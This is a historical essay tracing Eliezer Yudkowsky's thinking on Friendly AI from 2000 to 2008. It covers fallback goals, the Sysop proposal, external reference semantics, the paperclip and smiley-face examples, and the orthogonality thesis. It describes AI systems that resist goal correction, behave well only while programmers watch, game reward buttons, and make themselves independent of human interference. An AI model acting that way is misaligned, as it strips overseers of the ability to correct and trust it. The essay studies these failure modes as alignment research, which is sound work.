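Yudkowsky's reversal began with a possible exception to his conclusion that nobody could have a good reason to oppose the project. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if nothing was objectively right or wrong.

He could have answered quickly that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, so respecting anybody's preferences can't be especially right. He had taken roughly that position in 1996, and Fabulich's objection in 1999 had not changed his view much. This time he considered that people would have a motive to fight his project if it ignored their preferences, and to support a rival whose AI respected them. The conflict would start at once, before anyone knew whether life had a meaning, and it could prevent a good outcome even if life did have one.

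Some invented figures show why such people would want a different project. Suppose two projects differ only in what their AIs do if there is no objective morality. One AI lets people die and the other keeps them alive. A supporter is 90 per cent sure that objective morality exists, and scores survival at +100 and death at −100. The projects are equally good if objective morality exists, but if it doesn't, the safer project scores 200 points more. Its expected score is therefore 0.1 × 200 = 20 points higher. This advantage shrinks as the supporter grows more confident that objective morality exists, but reaches zero only at complete certainty.

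A fallback goal therefore seemed to have little downside, as long as it did not interfere with the AI's search for meaning. It would have no effect if life had a meaning, and it would satisfy people who feared that life had none. But Yudkowsky had argued since 1996 that values built into a mind could ruin the AI's search.

### Fairness to the people who paid

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought he had a theory that settled every question of justice and morality, and he saw the exception as a minor hole in it. He was a perfectionist, so he wanted to patch the hole, but he did not yet know how difficult that would be. He lists excuses he later heard from other people for ignoring the problem, such as that it is too hard, or that there is no time because humanity may destroy itself first. The second excuse would have fitted his own plan of January 2000 perfectly.

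He also felt that he owed something to Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Institute. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky thought that Atkins would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless, and he did not want to "taint the ethics of our cooperation." He believed that people who help out of altruism should be doing what they think they are doing, and should have no cause to regret it. He felt unable to keep quiet, because he tried to live so that his thoughts could be broadcast to the world without embarrassing him. He also thought honesty was practical, since people are poor deceivers and somebody might invent a reliable lie detector within thirty years.

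So he asked how a programmer would write a fallback morality into a machine. He remembers this as the first time he thought technically about giving an AI a morality without relying on a mysterious essence of rightness. He knew by then that a single great moral principle would not be enough, and that labelling code "goodness" does not make a program understand goodness. In his view, his reasons for starting hardly mattered. He got better at the problem because he worked on its details, which his earlier arguments had let him avoid.

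That explanation is plausible, but Yudkowsky wrote it partly to rebuke people who have clever reasons for not working on the problem. His September 2000 post confirms that he had changed his mind about fallback goals, and roughly when, but nothing he wrote to the list that month confirms the part about Atkins.

### The two-case design

On 14 September 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he needed to write a web page specifically about Friendly AI. He was answering Samantha Atkins, a list member who had criticised his design. She thought his account of interim goals merely conceded that programmers must give an AI some initial goals and put off choosing them. He replied that the AI could start running without any goals from a programmer. But he now believed, as he had not two years earlier, that programmers could give it default goals to carry out "in the event that there is no 'meaning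 of life'."

If an objective morality existed, the AI would therefore look for it and act on it, as in the old design; if none existed, it would carry out the default goals. Yudkowsky still expected the interim goal of finding the meaning of life to emerge by itself, but he thought a programmer who knew this could make it part of a coherent whole.

Atkins had also argued that moral questions are questions of fact only if the underlying values are, and that the central value of any moral system is probably hard-wired or arbitrary. Yudkowsky rejected "hard-wired" as an engineering impossibility, but otherwise called her view "one of two possibilities." This was a large concession, because he had once excluded that possibility from his calculations.

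His evidence that the design would work was weaker. He had moved from the old goal system to the two-case one himself, which gave him some confidence that an AI with both parts would not drop the default goals and go back to pure searching. He thought he could build a Friendly AI at all mainly because its abstract goal system would be the same as his own. But he was one person, with other human motives, and his experience could not show how a program that rewrites itself would treat the same ideas.

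Yudkowsky did not explain in the post how the AI would decide that it had searched long enough, or what would keep people safe until then. The default goals applied only if there was no objective morality, so a supporter who wanted to survive regardless of the moral truth would still have had a reason to object.

### The Sysop

Atkins directed most of her criticism at the "Sysop", Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly superintelligence might do with its power. *Creating Friendly AI* describes the Sysop (short for "system operator") as an operating system for all the matter in human space, something between a friendly genie and a law of physics. Nobody could kill, injure or alter another person without permission, because the Sysop would not carry out the action. People could otherwise do as they liked with their own share of the Solar System, and could ask the Sysop to upgrade them to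 superintelligence.

Atkins doubted that such a machine could settle human disputes without ever having experienced human life. She argued that a machine trained to model people well enough might take on some of their troubles. Fabulich asked in reply whether dog trainers start to think like dogs, and she said they do, as far as they need to to predict the dog. Yudkowsky sided with Fabulich. He wrote that people have to sympathise in order to understand, because they rely on emotional machinery in the brain that they cannot simulate abstractly, whereas an AI with the source code for an emotion could simulate it directly.

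That answers the worry about understanding, but it deals less well with the worry about contagion. Yudkowsky added that for such a mind, implementing something and understanding it are equivalent, so a builder would still have to make sure that simulated human anger never affected the Sysop's decisions.

Her deeper objection was that any intelligent system may rebel if other minds control it and block its goals. She argued that this needs no evolved emotions because rebellion is a logical response to conflict. Yudkowsky answered "Precisely." He said that if humans got in the way of an AI whose goal was to be friendly to them, it would remove the interference and leave the humans alone, because harming them would defeat its goal. He concluded that "of course" the Sysop would invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human interference.

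His reply shows why a machine with the right goal would not turn on people. But the same reasoning would lead a machine with a slightly wrong goal to make itself independent, and people would then be unable to correct it. Atkins warned him not to assume that anyone had a reasonably complete grasp of the problem. He agreed, but said that he could write a complete set of instructions for the Sysop "RIGHT NOW" if he had to, with some dangerous shortcuts, most of which would involve relying temporarily on trustworthy humans.

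### From a web page to a theory

The promised web page grew to nearly the length of a book. The Institute released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, along with a set of guidelines for other developers. In version 1.0, Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He wanted this to remain true however intelligent the AI became, so he ruled out any method that relied on keeping it stupid or feeding it false information.

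Yudkowsky told designers to plan for the worst, as an engineer builds a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic. They should assume that the AI could reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, would have its own nanotechnology, and could probably hide unfriendly thoughts. They should also assume that its programmers had made fundamental philosophical mistakes. In January 2000 he had wanted the engineers to run the final stage without interference. He now held that "programmer error is nearly certain" and that a design had to survive it.

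He divided the work into three problems. *Content* means getting particular decisions right, *acquisition* means enabling the AI to learn what Friendliness is, and *structure* means making it want to learn. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest in absolute terms, but that builders would have to solve it anyway to make an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous. A smarter AI would also be better at learning about Friendliness, if it wanted to. He therefore considered structure the only problem unique to Friendly AI.

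With this division, Yudkowsky addressed the gap in his 1996 argument between finding out what is right and doing it. An AI could still use its intelligence to learn most of what is right, but its builders had to give it the goal of learning it.

For the content, he provisionally settled on respect for what each individual wants. A Friendly AI should avoid causing pain, death or alteration that people have not chosen, try to prevent these when it sees them, and otherwise try to grant people's requests. He thought death might be wrong only "insofar as some individual doesn't want to die." This answers the question about Brian Atkins, because his wish to live would count without any proof that his life had a meaning.

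Yudkowsky knew that consent would be hard to define. He quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which a citizen of a computer-run society can spend thousands of years in madness because nobody may intervene without permission. He asked in brackets how the society defined consent and why the citizen had not authorised help in advance. He treated such questions as fine details the AI would have to work out.

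### One supergoal

The AI in *Creating Friendly AI* has Friendliness as its only supergoal. All its other goals, including self-improvement, are subgoals. A more capable Friendly AI can do more good, so self-improvement is worth pursuing as long as the AI expects it to lead to more Friendliness. Yudkowsky warned programmers against making self-improvement a supergoal, even if they wanted the AI to concentrate on it. In his plan of January 2000, however, the seed AI's goal had been "better thinking."

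He gave a mathematical version of the ideal. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability that an action leads to the world-state *w*, *F*(*w*) the degree to which *w* fulfils the supergoal, and *V* the value of fulfilling it. The action's desirability is the sum of *P*(*w*) × *F*(*w*) × *V* over all possible *w*. The formula has no subgoals. A mind with unlimited computing power would not need them, and a real mind uses them only to avoid recalculating everything for each decision.

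Friendliness therefore does not have to overrule other goals, because a subgoal that stops serving it loses its value. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI that has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. Its supergoal is to cause a loud noise, which is worth 100. During a thunderstorm, the AI observes that flashes of light are usually followed by noise. It becomes 80 per cent confident that flashes *cause* noise, and expects that, if they do, a flash will produce noise 95 per cent of the time. It can make a flash with the monitor, which counts as a loss of 1.

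Yudkowsky also allows a 1 per cent chance that real lightning will strike at the right moment, which slightly reduces the benefit of acting. If *p* is the AI's confidence that flashes cause noise, the net value of flashing the monitor is then 94.05*p* − 1. The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. It would expect silence 5 per cent of the time if the theory were true and always if it were false, so its confidence falls from 80 per cent to (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2), or about 17 per cent.

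| Failed attempts | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net value of another flash | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 | Flashes the monitor |
| 1 | 17% | 14.99 | Tries again |
| 2 | 1% | −0.06 | Stops |

After two failures the AI stops flashing the monitor. It needs no pain or frustration to do so, because the flashing was worth only what it was likely to achieve. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a system in which value spreads by association. Such a system would come to value flashes because they occur together with noise, and would keep flashing the monitor even when no noise followed.

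A useful subgoal can still survive many failures. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers tell the AI, with 98 per cent confidence, that curiosity leads to a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand attempts. The AI would need 6,086 failures in a row before its confidence in this claim fell to 10 per cent.

The thunder example also shows a limit of the method. Failure corrects the AI's beliefs about how to reach its supergoal, a loud noise, but never leads it to reconsider whether that supergoal is worth having. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes an AI that controls a city's traffic and has the bare supergoal of reducing congestion. It might start running over pedestrians to speed up the traffic because it has never occurred to it that this is bad.

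### Goals that the AI may correct

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. Yudkowsky imagines one with three supergoals, whose programmers decide that the third was a mistake. If the AI lets them delete that goal, its future version will pursue only two of its present goals instead of all three. That outcome is worse by the AI's present goals, so it resists the correction.

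His remedy, which he called "external reference semantics", was to make the AI uncertain about its supergoal. The AI would treat the programmers' description of Friendliness as evidence about something outside the AI, which they might have described wrongly. An AI that aimed to be Friendly would therefore welcome corrections, because they would help it achieve that goal.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is 90 per cent sure some action is Friendly. He imagines 100,000 possible worlds to work out how the programmers' comments should change that probability.

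| What the programmer says | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that it is Friendly, given the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |
| "Unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |

A single word from the programmer can therefore overturn a strong belief. This depends on the AI's assumption that a programmer calls a Friendly action "unfriendly" only once in 10,000 cases. If it expected that mistake once in twenty cases, it would still think the action had a 33 per cent chance of being Friendly after hearing "unfriendly".

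The AI would get such expectations mostly from the programmers. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular, but he thought the circularity was not fatal because the AI could test whether the programmers were reliable. He insisted that they must never exaggerate. If they called statements "99 per cent certain" and one in five proved false, the AI would learn to read "99" as "80", and might distrust everything else they had told it.

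Testing works well for factual claims, such as the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. Friendliness is harder to test, because the AI cannot check it by observation. If all the programmers share a moral error, their comments will agree, and the AI will have no obvious way to detect the error. Yudkowsky described an ideal AI that would do the Friendly thing even then, and would redesign itself if somebody later found a better philosophy. To do this, it would have to share the ways people choose between moralities, such as a preference for consistency and a dislike of obvious bias.

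He also warned that uncertainty alone was not enough. If certain events can raise or lower the weight of a supergoal, the AI may pursue those events, even if the weight is called a probability. An AI whose goal is to get the programmers to type "Friendly" differs from one whose goal is to *be* Friendly, although the two may behave alike while the programmers are watching.

### Selfishness and rebellion

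Yudkowsky thought people worried about the wrong failures because they imagined AIs as humans. A human who is punched in the nose feels a rush of adrenaline and clenches their fists. A young AI, he wrote, might only observe that a fist had bumped into its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the human meant to hurt it, that humans change their behaviour when they expect retaliation, and that hitting back would serve its own goals.

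People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would find retaliation useful and so turn it into an instinct. He replied that humans need the instinct because their neurons are slow, whereas a computer can reason through each case afresh in almost no time. An instinct might save the AI a millisecond, but that would not be worth it by the standard of its supergoal, because the AI would also retaliate when doing so harmed that goal.

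He applied the same reasoning to selfishness. Evolution works mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals centre on themselves. Nobody has to suppress selfishness in an AI, he argued, because "an observer-centered goal system is something that's added to a mind." The AI may look after its own hardware, but only as a person looks after a useful computer. Rebellion, in the sense of deep resentment against one's masters, comes from millions of years of tribal politics in which people with low status lost out on food and mates.

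This is a good argument against Hollywood's picture of robots, and it also weakens some of Vinge's comparisons, since his prisoner and his willing slave both had human motives. It is less reassuring about what an AI might do to people. The traffic controller in the footnote kills pedestrians without being selfish, and Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might try to exterminate humanity, claiming only that it would not make speeches about how humans had become obsolete.

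Treating AIs kindly would not be enough either. Yudkowsky argued that any sufficiently intelligent AI will cooperate with others of roughly equal power, because they have things it wants and can hurt it. This is true whether the AI is Friendly, wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, or ultimately aims to exterminate humanity. That reason to cooperate disappears when the AI becomes strong enough to do without people, and only friendship that the programmers had built in would remain. So good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is stronger.

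He still opposed Asimov-style laws, but his reasons had shifted. In 1996 he had feared that they would prevent a Power from doing what was right. By 2001 he stressed that safeguards against the AI's own will would come too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." But he favoured safeguards that a Friendly AI would agree to, such as protection against damage from radiation or faulty code. He also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which the AI simulates a slower, more biased version of itself that has false moral information and an instinct to kill. The AI would then see whether its Friendliness survived. His plan of January 2000 had no such test.

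### Confidence and doubt in 2001

By June 2001 Yudkowsky believed that somebody had to design a machine's morality and that the future of humanity depended on doing it well. He remained confident that it could be done. He advised his readers not to give up hope too soon, and wanted them to be able to look back and say, "We won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin." He called this a standard to aim for, since people who expect to win narrowly usually lose. He also did not think it would be very hard to make Friendliness survive faulty programming once the AI could write the code itself.

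Yudkowsky's strategy had changed less than his theory. He still considered a very fast takeoff most likely and expected the first superintelligence to develop nanotechnology and guide humanity through the Singularity. The thought that an AI's goal system might be wrong gave him a new reason to welcome delay, but he did not advocate it. The table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus.

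He had not given up on moral truth either. He wanted a Friendly AI to be able to choose between moralities so that it could "seek out the true philosophy of Friendliness," and he wrote that Friendliness and rightness eventually begin to look like the same thing. He now wanted programmers to build in the search for the right answer, which in 1996 he had expected any intelligent mind to undertake.

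Yudkowsky's doubt that a superintelligence could have a worthless goal had weakened, though it is hard to say by how much. In April 2001 he still thought such a mind would probably be super-ethical. In June he could imagine an intelligent AI devoted to cheesecake, and he defined an unfriendly transhuman AI as one that might take people apart for spare atoms. But he gave little weight to some of the ways a machine might acquire a worthless goal. Critics had suggested that a mind that counts its successes would come to value the counter itself, and would consume whole solar systems to store ever larger numbers. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would judge this future by its present goals and see it as a breakdown. He rightly called it a fallacy that this must happen to every mind, but his argument does not show that it could never happen to a badly built one.

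Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to another story, in which somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the Solar System into a computer to do so, killing everyone. He observed that the story frightens people only because they can all tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. If builders could make an AI that fully understood how people reach this judgement, he wrote, they might not need to compromise on the design. But the AI would also have to care about the judgement, which was the problem he had called structure.

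Vinge has only a small place in the text. His name appears in the glossary to explain the word "Power", which there means a mind with billions or trillions of times the computing power of the Earth's population. Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity is also in the glossary, but is credited only to "Singularity analysis". The reference list contains nothing by him, though this is weak evidence about 2001 because somebody revised the list later, and it now includes a 2002 article and a web page accessed in 2012. The list does include Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and Drexler wrote an endorsement for the front of the work. Yet Yudkowsky tells designers to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI, which is what Vinge had argued against Drexler in 1993.

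## The end of the belief in default morality, 2002 to 2008

In 2001 Yudkowsky still thought of Friendly AI mainly as a precaution. He thought that builders who did not know whether a design would be Friendly should choose another that they knew would be. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post about this period, says that he was unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He lost his remaining doubt when he noticed that human intelligence, natural selection and an imaginary device in a story he was writing all do the same kind of work. He called anything that does this work an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible."

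### Three cases of one thing

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing a book chapter about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He saw the two as opposites, because natural selection is blind and has to try everything out in reality, while a person can look ahead and try things out in imagination. He drew a similar contrast that April on the SL4 mailing list, where many of the Extropians' arguments about AI had continued. *Patterns and intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes evolution as a process that people can apply to any problem, but that solves only some of them and cannot do many things that human intelligence can.

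Emil Gilliam, who had read a draft of the chapter, pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of an AI looked much like his picture of a human mind. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and replied that engineers probably couldn't build one, because they wouldn't understand it while building it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse, and wrote that people suppose a flying machine needs feathers when they don't understand flight well enough to build one in other shapes.

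The third case came from a science-fiction story that he never finished. Its plot depended on a physical effect, neither a mind nor a form of evolution, that forced a certain outcome to happen. If it forced C, it also forced B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. He compared this effect to the "Outcome Pump" in another of his blog posts, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The Outcome Pump is a time machine that resets the world with a probability that its user has set for each outcome. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building might make a reset less likely the further his mother gets from the building's centre.

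The pump also has a regret button, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. In the post, the user reaches for the button, but a flaming beam falls and kills them before they can press it. That future scores very well because nobody pressed the button. The pump does not think, so it has not outwitted anybody; it only makes some futures much more likely than others.

| Process | How it selects | What it tends to produce |
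|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variants that leave more offspring become more common | Organisms that are good at reproducing |
| Human intelligence | A person imagines the results of several actions and picks one | What that person wants |
| Outcome Pump | Time resets after low-scoring outcomes | A future that scores well on the user's function |

### Why a clever machine need not reconsider its goals

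Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" had misled him because it suggests someone who wants things. We can ask whether such a person has good goals, is wise enough to judge between them, or will notice that they aren't what their teachers meant, but these questions make little sense for the Outcome Pump. He now pictured an AI in the same way. Its sensors take in information, a model predicts what each possible action would lead to, a function scores those outcomes, and the machine takes the action with the best score. With a different function, the same machine would steer the future toward different outcomes.

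Suppose a machine controls the electricity supply of a town of 1,000 people during a week of extreme cold. It has three options, and its world model makes the following predictions.

| Option | People who survive | Paperclips produced | Rank if the function counts survivors | Rank if it counts paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the homes | 990 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Divide the power | 900 | 4 million | 2 | 2 |
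| Run the paperclip factory | 200 | 10 million | 3 | 1 |

The machine heats the homes if it has the first function and runs the factory if it has the second. Both versions know that running the factory will kill 800 people, and neither has made a factual or arithmetic mistake. The paperclip version may know that people would call its choice monstrous, but this does not affect the ranking, because its function counts only paperclips. If it became intelligent enough to get more power out of the plant, it would make more paperclips.

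If the paperclip version had a fourth option, to rewrite its function to count survivors, the machine would reject that option. Its model would predict that the rewritten machine would heat the homes and make no paperclips, so the rewrite would score zero. Yudkowsky later made the same point with a human example. If somebody offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die and knows he would kill them after taking it. Yudkowsky called this a rough argument that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep the motives they started with.

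In 1996 he had expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to look for a justification for each of its goals and to replace any that had none. The machine in the example has no part that does this. It would have one only if a designer added it, for instance by scoring outcomes by how well they fit some standard that the machine has to discover, as the 2001 design tried to do.

The mathematics was not new to him. His 2001 formula for the desirability of an action would have worked equally well with a worthless supergoal, though he had not yet accepted that implication when he wrote it. The example assumes a machine that keeps its predictions separate from its scores. It shows that such a machine can be highly capable without having good goals, but not that every capable mind works this way.

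### What the 1997 design would have done

Yudkowsky then looked back at the AI he had wanted to build in 1997. He had never quite admitted to himself that it would certainly have wiped out humanity, and for no purpose. He concluded that, as far as the design was coherent enough to do anything, it would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

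One reader complained that the post did not explain how he got from optimization processes to this verdict. The old interim goal supplies the missing step. The 1997 machine was supposed to serve an unknown meaning of life, so it would have preferred whatever was useful for any possible meaning. Suppose it considers 1,000 equally likely candidates, and that achieving the right one is worth 1. Working fully toward a single candidate is worth 0.001, because the guess is probably wrong. Building tools that will make it 1 per cent better at achieving whichever candidate proves right is worth 0.01, ten times as much. So it builds tools, and then has the same reason to build more. If life has no objective meaning, it will never find the evidence it needs to start using them. People and their cities are made of matter it could turn into tools, and the goal gives it no reason to spare them.

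In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he knew at once not to say he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to console himself that he had no code ready to run, because he had intended to write it.

He concluded that he had to stop and say he did not yet know how to build an AI. He thought this was hard because other researchers respect people who have code, or will write some once they get money, and look down on anyone who says "I'm not ready." He had absorbed the same attitude. He had also never really felt that the project could fail. Even when he accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he had believed that if humanity survived it, the Singularity would happen and would be too smart to go wrong. Now he saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me," even if his project was the best available and he had excellent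 arguments for every risk he took, like the arguments behind his January 2000 plan.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that this strategy was risky too. He argued that someone who works on Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI will probably miss important things, and will probably finish after somebody else has built a powerful machine. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness is not a separate module, and that working on it means working on AI while ruling out the large class of unstable designs. Legg replied that this did not change his point, since a small group was attempting an even harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods.

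Whether Legg or Yudkowsky is right depends on how bad the hasty designs are. Suppose a careful project has a 5 per cent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of a good result. Its overall chance of success is 2.5 per cent. Suppose a hasty project has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. If its design has a 1 per cent chance of turning out well, its overall chance is 0.5 per cent, and the careful project is better. If that 1 per cent is raised to 10, the overall chance becomes 5 per cent, and Legg's worry is justified. Yudkowsky thought the hasty designs he had seen were certain to fail.

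### Drift and freezing on the SL4 list

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building a system called Novamente, had his own doubts about Friendliness. In *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), a draft he sent to SL4 in March, he agreed that an AI might one day be too intelligent for people to control and that its values would then matter greatly. Novamente's designers could imitate Yudkowsky's single supergoal by keeping a goal called "MaximizeFriendliness" always active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as means to it. But he was not convinced that the system would keep this goal once it began to redesign itself.

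If a self-modifying AI makes a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will use this poorer judgement to guide the next redesign, which may make its judgement poorer still. If every redesign preserved 99 per cent of its accuracy, it would have 37 per cent left after 100 redesigns and less than 1 per cent after 500. Goertzel doubted that builders could prevent this by telling the system never to change its idea of Friendliness, because a concept gets its meaning from its links to other concepts, and those would change too. He suggested keeping the system in constant contact with friendly humans, since people who live together tend to keep their concepts consistent with one another's, but he did not claim that this would certainly work.

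In another discussion in May, Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, from which researchers had learned how badly intuition can judge the stability of a complex system. He expected serious study to begin once there were AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment on. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He wrote that the builders of a Friendly AI would have failed if people looked at the finished AI and saw a complex system drifting rather than "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself." In the same post, he warned that moral argument could not create such a mind, because only a mind that was already Friendly would listen. He therefore no longer expected such a mind to appear by itself. But he did not explain to Goertzel how to stop small errors from accumulating before the AI reached that state.

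That December Yudkowsky argued with Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who wanted to train AIs by reinforcing behaviour that made people happy and weakening behaviour that made them unhappy. Yudkowsky replied that such a system would freeze its goals, including any errors in them, as soon as it could modify itself. Further reinforcement would change those goals, so the system would delete the parts that deliver it, for the same reason that the paperclip machine rejects the rewrite.

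Hibbard found it interesting that Goertzel had raised exactly the opposite objection. Hibbard admitted that nobody could prove that a concern for human happiness would never drift, but told his critics to ask any sane mother whether she would change her brain so that she no longer loved her children. His example also supports Yudkowsky's argument, because a machine with a mistaken goal would protect it for the same reason that the mother protects her love. The same machine can also both drift and freeze, since it may fail to notice some changes to its goals and deliberately prevent others, and neither tendency moves it closer to what is right.

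Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard also explains why a clever teenager might have thought that intelligence makes people good. Early humans constantly argued about one another's motives, so they evolved altruistic motives together with a talent for presenting selfish acts as altruistic. A person intelligent enough to see through these excuses may become a genuine altruist. Intelligence does improve such a person's behaviour, but only by releasing altruistic motives that had already evolved. A machine has no such history, and Yudkowsky told Hibbard that designers would have to transfer the moral complexity to it.

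### The smiling faces

On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky gave Hibbard a more vivid objection. He described an AI whose goal was happiness as it appears in human faces, voices and body language, which human experts had taught it to recognise. Quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy that goal. The AI would seem to work properly until it was strong enough to replace people with them.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaces the mannequins with smiley faces. Programmers train an AI to make humans smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it tells jokes and cures diseases, and its programmers are delighted. But their examples fit the goal of making people happy and the goal of making as many smile-shaped objects as possible equally well. Both goals lead to the same actions until the AI can build things atom by atom. It may then cover the solar system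 with microscopic smiling faces. A 70-kilogram adult can produce only one smile at a time, but contains enough matter for 70 billion faces if each weighs a millionth of a gram.

The AI may understand what its programmers meant, but it doesn't have the goal of doing it. In Yudkowsky's other example, users press a reward button when an AI pleases them, and the AI goes on to fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. In 2001 he had tended to dismiss such stories because he thought an AI would see that future as a breakdown.

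Hibbard never accepted the argument. In 2006 Yudkowsky criticised him by name in a draft chapter for a 2001 proposal, explaining that many researchers had made the same mistake but Hibbard had published it. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, and had not shown a general problem. Hibbard was right that a better learner might tell a person from a smiley face. But it would still have to choose among all the goals that fit its training, and its programmers cannot show it examples of situations nobody has thought of.

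*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* divides Friendly AI into three problems. Designers must keep a goal intact while the AI rewrites itself, choose something nice for it to do, and find a kind of goal that does not automatically wipe out the human species. Yudkowsky called the last problem the hard part. He considered the first, which had worried Goertzel, relatively straightforward in theory. He thought wiping out humanity was much easier, because somebody only had to tinker with designs until one began to improve itself. Faster computers would help the tinkerers, he thought, but would not help with Friendliness at all. He apologised for still using the term "Artificial Intelligence" and said that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

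Most of the paper is nevertheless about the second problem. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together." It would act where these wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and if the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would have to stop safely instead of guessing.

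This plan keeps part of his early belief by assuming that people who think longer will want better things. In 1996 he had expected the AI to find those things by pure reasoning, but now it has to learn them from human minds. If people's improved wishes conflicted, no higher authority would settle the matter, and the plan might produce nothing.

### Objections to the optimizer picture

When *My Naturalistic Awakening* appeared in September 2008, a reader called Roko welcomed Yudkowsky's attempt to think about minds as physical systems, but thought he had become too fond of optimization. Roko said that some minds, including his own, were not optimizers, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become optimizers. He also saw no reason to build an optimizer just because it is easy to describe in mathematics, especially if human values did not fit the mathematics.

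A reader named Richard asked him for an example of a mind that does not maximise anything. Roko offered a program that outputs A, then B, then A again, for ever. No fixed scoring of A and B explains this, because A would have to score higher at one moment and B at the next. Shane answered that one could score whole histories, giving 1 to a history in which A and B alternate and 0 to all others. Roko replied that every possible agent would then count as a maximiser. He was right that this makes the claim empty, since even a stone would count as one under a function that gives 1 to lying still.

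Yudkowsky evidently wrote a further reply, in which he conceded the first objection. He agreed that humans were "hacks" and did not regard them as maximisers of expected utility, but he thought the insight still held. He did not address there whether self-modifying minds become optimisers, but other readers did. One expected the first AI to be a mass of shortcuts that happened to work, full of old code it could not easily remove, and therefore less likely to improve suddenly. Another agreed that AIs would use shortcuts but expected them to come closer to the ideal as they gained resources.

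The example of Gandhi and the pill applies only to a mind that knows what it wants. A mind with muddled or conflicting motives might change them unpredictably. That makes Yudkowsky's paperclip machine a less reliable guide to real AIs, but it does not revive the belief that superintelligences are moral by default, since a mind whose goals shift has no particular tendency to settle on good ones.

### When the change happened

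Yudkowsky presents the insight as a single moment, but he is unsure when it came. He says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that people who were there have corrected his memory once, and that he does not know the order of events or even the years. He puts it in late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published five days later. One reader thought most of it had happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out "in late 2000 or early 2001". Version 1.0 dates from June 2001, so this reader's memory is also inexact. Another reader quoted a post of 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky still treated AI as the practical route because nobody would pay for research on improving human intelligence, and asked whether he wrote it before or after the realization.

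The surviving posts suggest a slower change. In February 2002 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that without extra design work, an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable," even if people thought them stupid and wrong. By then he held the central point, that a mind does not correct its goals merely because it is intelligent. In his December reply to Hibbard he applied it confidently to a particular design, though he also urged Hibbard to ask how far "supermorality" could go in minds free of evolution's limits. By May 2003 he was describing the mannequins. So the insight of late 2002 probably didn't so much give him a new argument as make him apply one he already had to his own old plans. His website later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

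### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave this conclusion its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like positions on the two axes of a graph, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. The word "almost" is needed because a very simple mind cannot pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a mind that wants above all to be stupid will not remain intelligent for long. The superintelligence Bostrom imagined in 1998, which wanted only to make park benches, would have been an example of the thesis.

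One argument for it starts with a superintelligence that does good by scoring outcomes and choosing the one that scores highest. Reversing the sign of its scores would make it equally skilled at doing harm. This assumes that a designer can change the scores and leave the rest of the mind alone, which may be false of minds that grow in a less orderly way.

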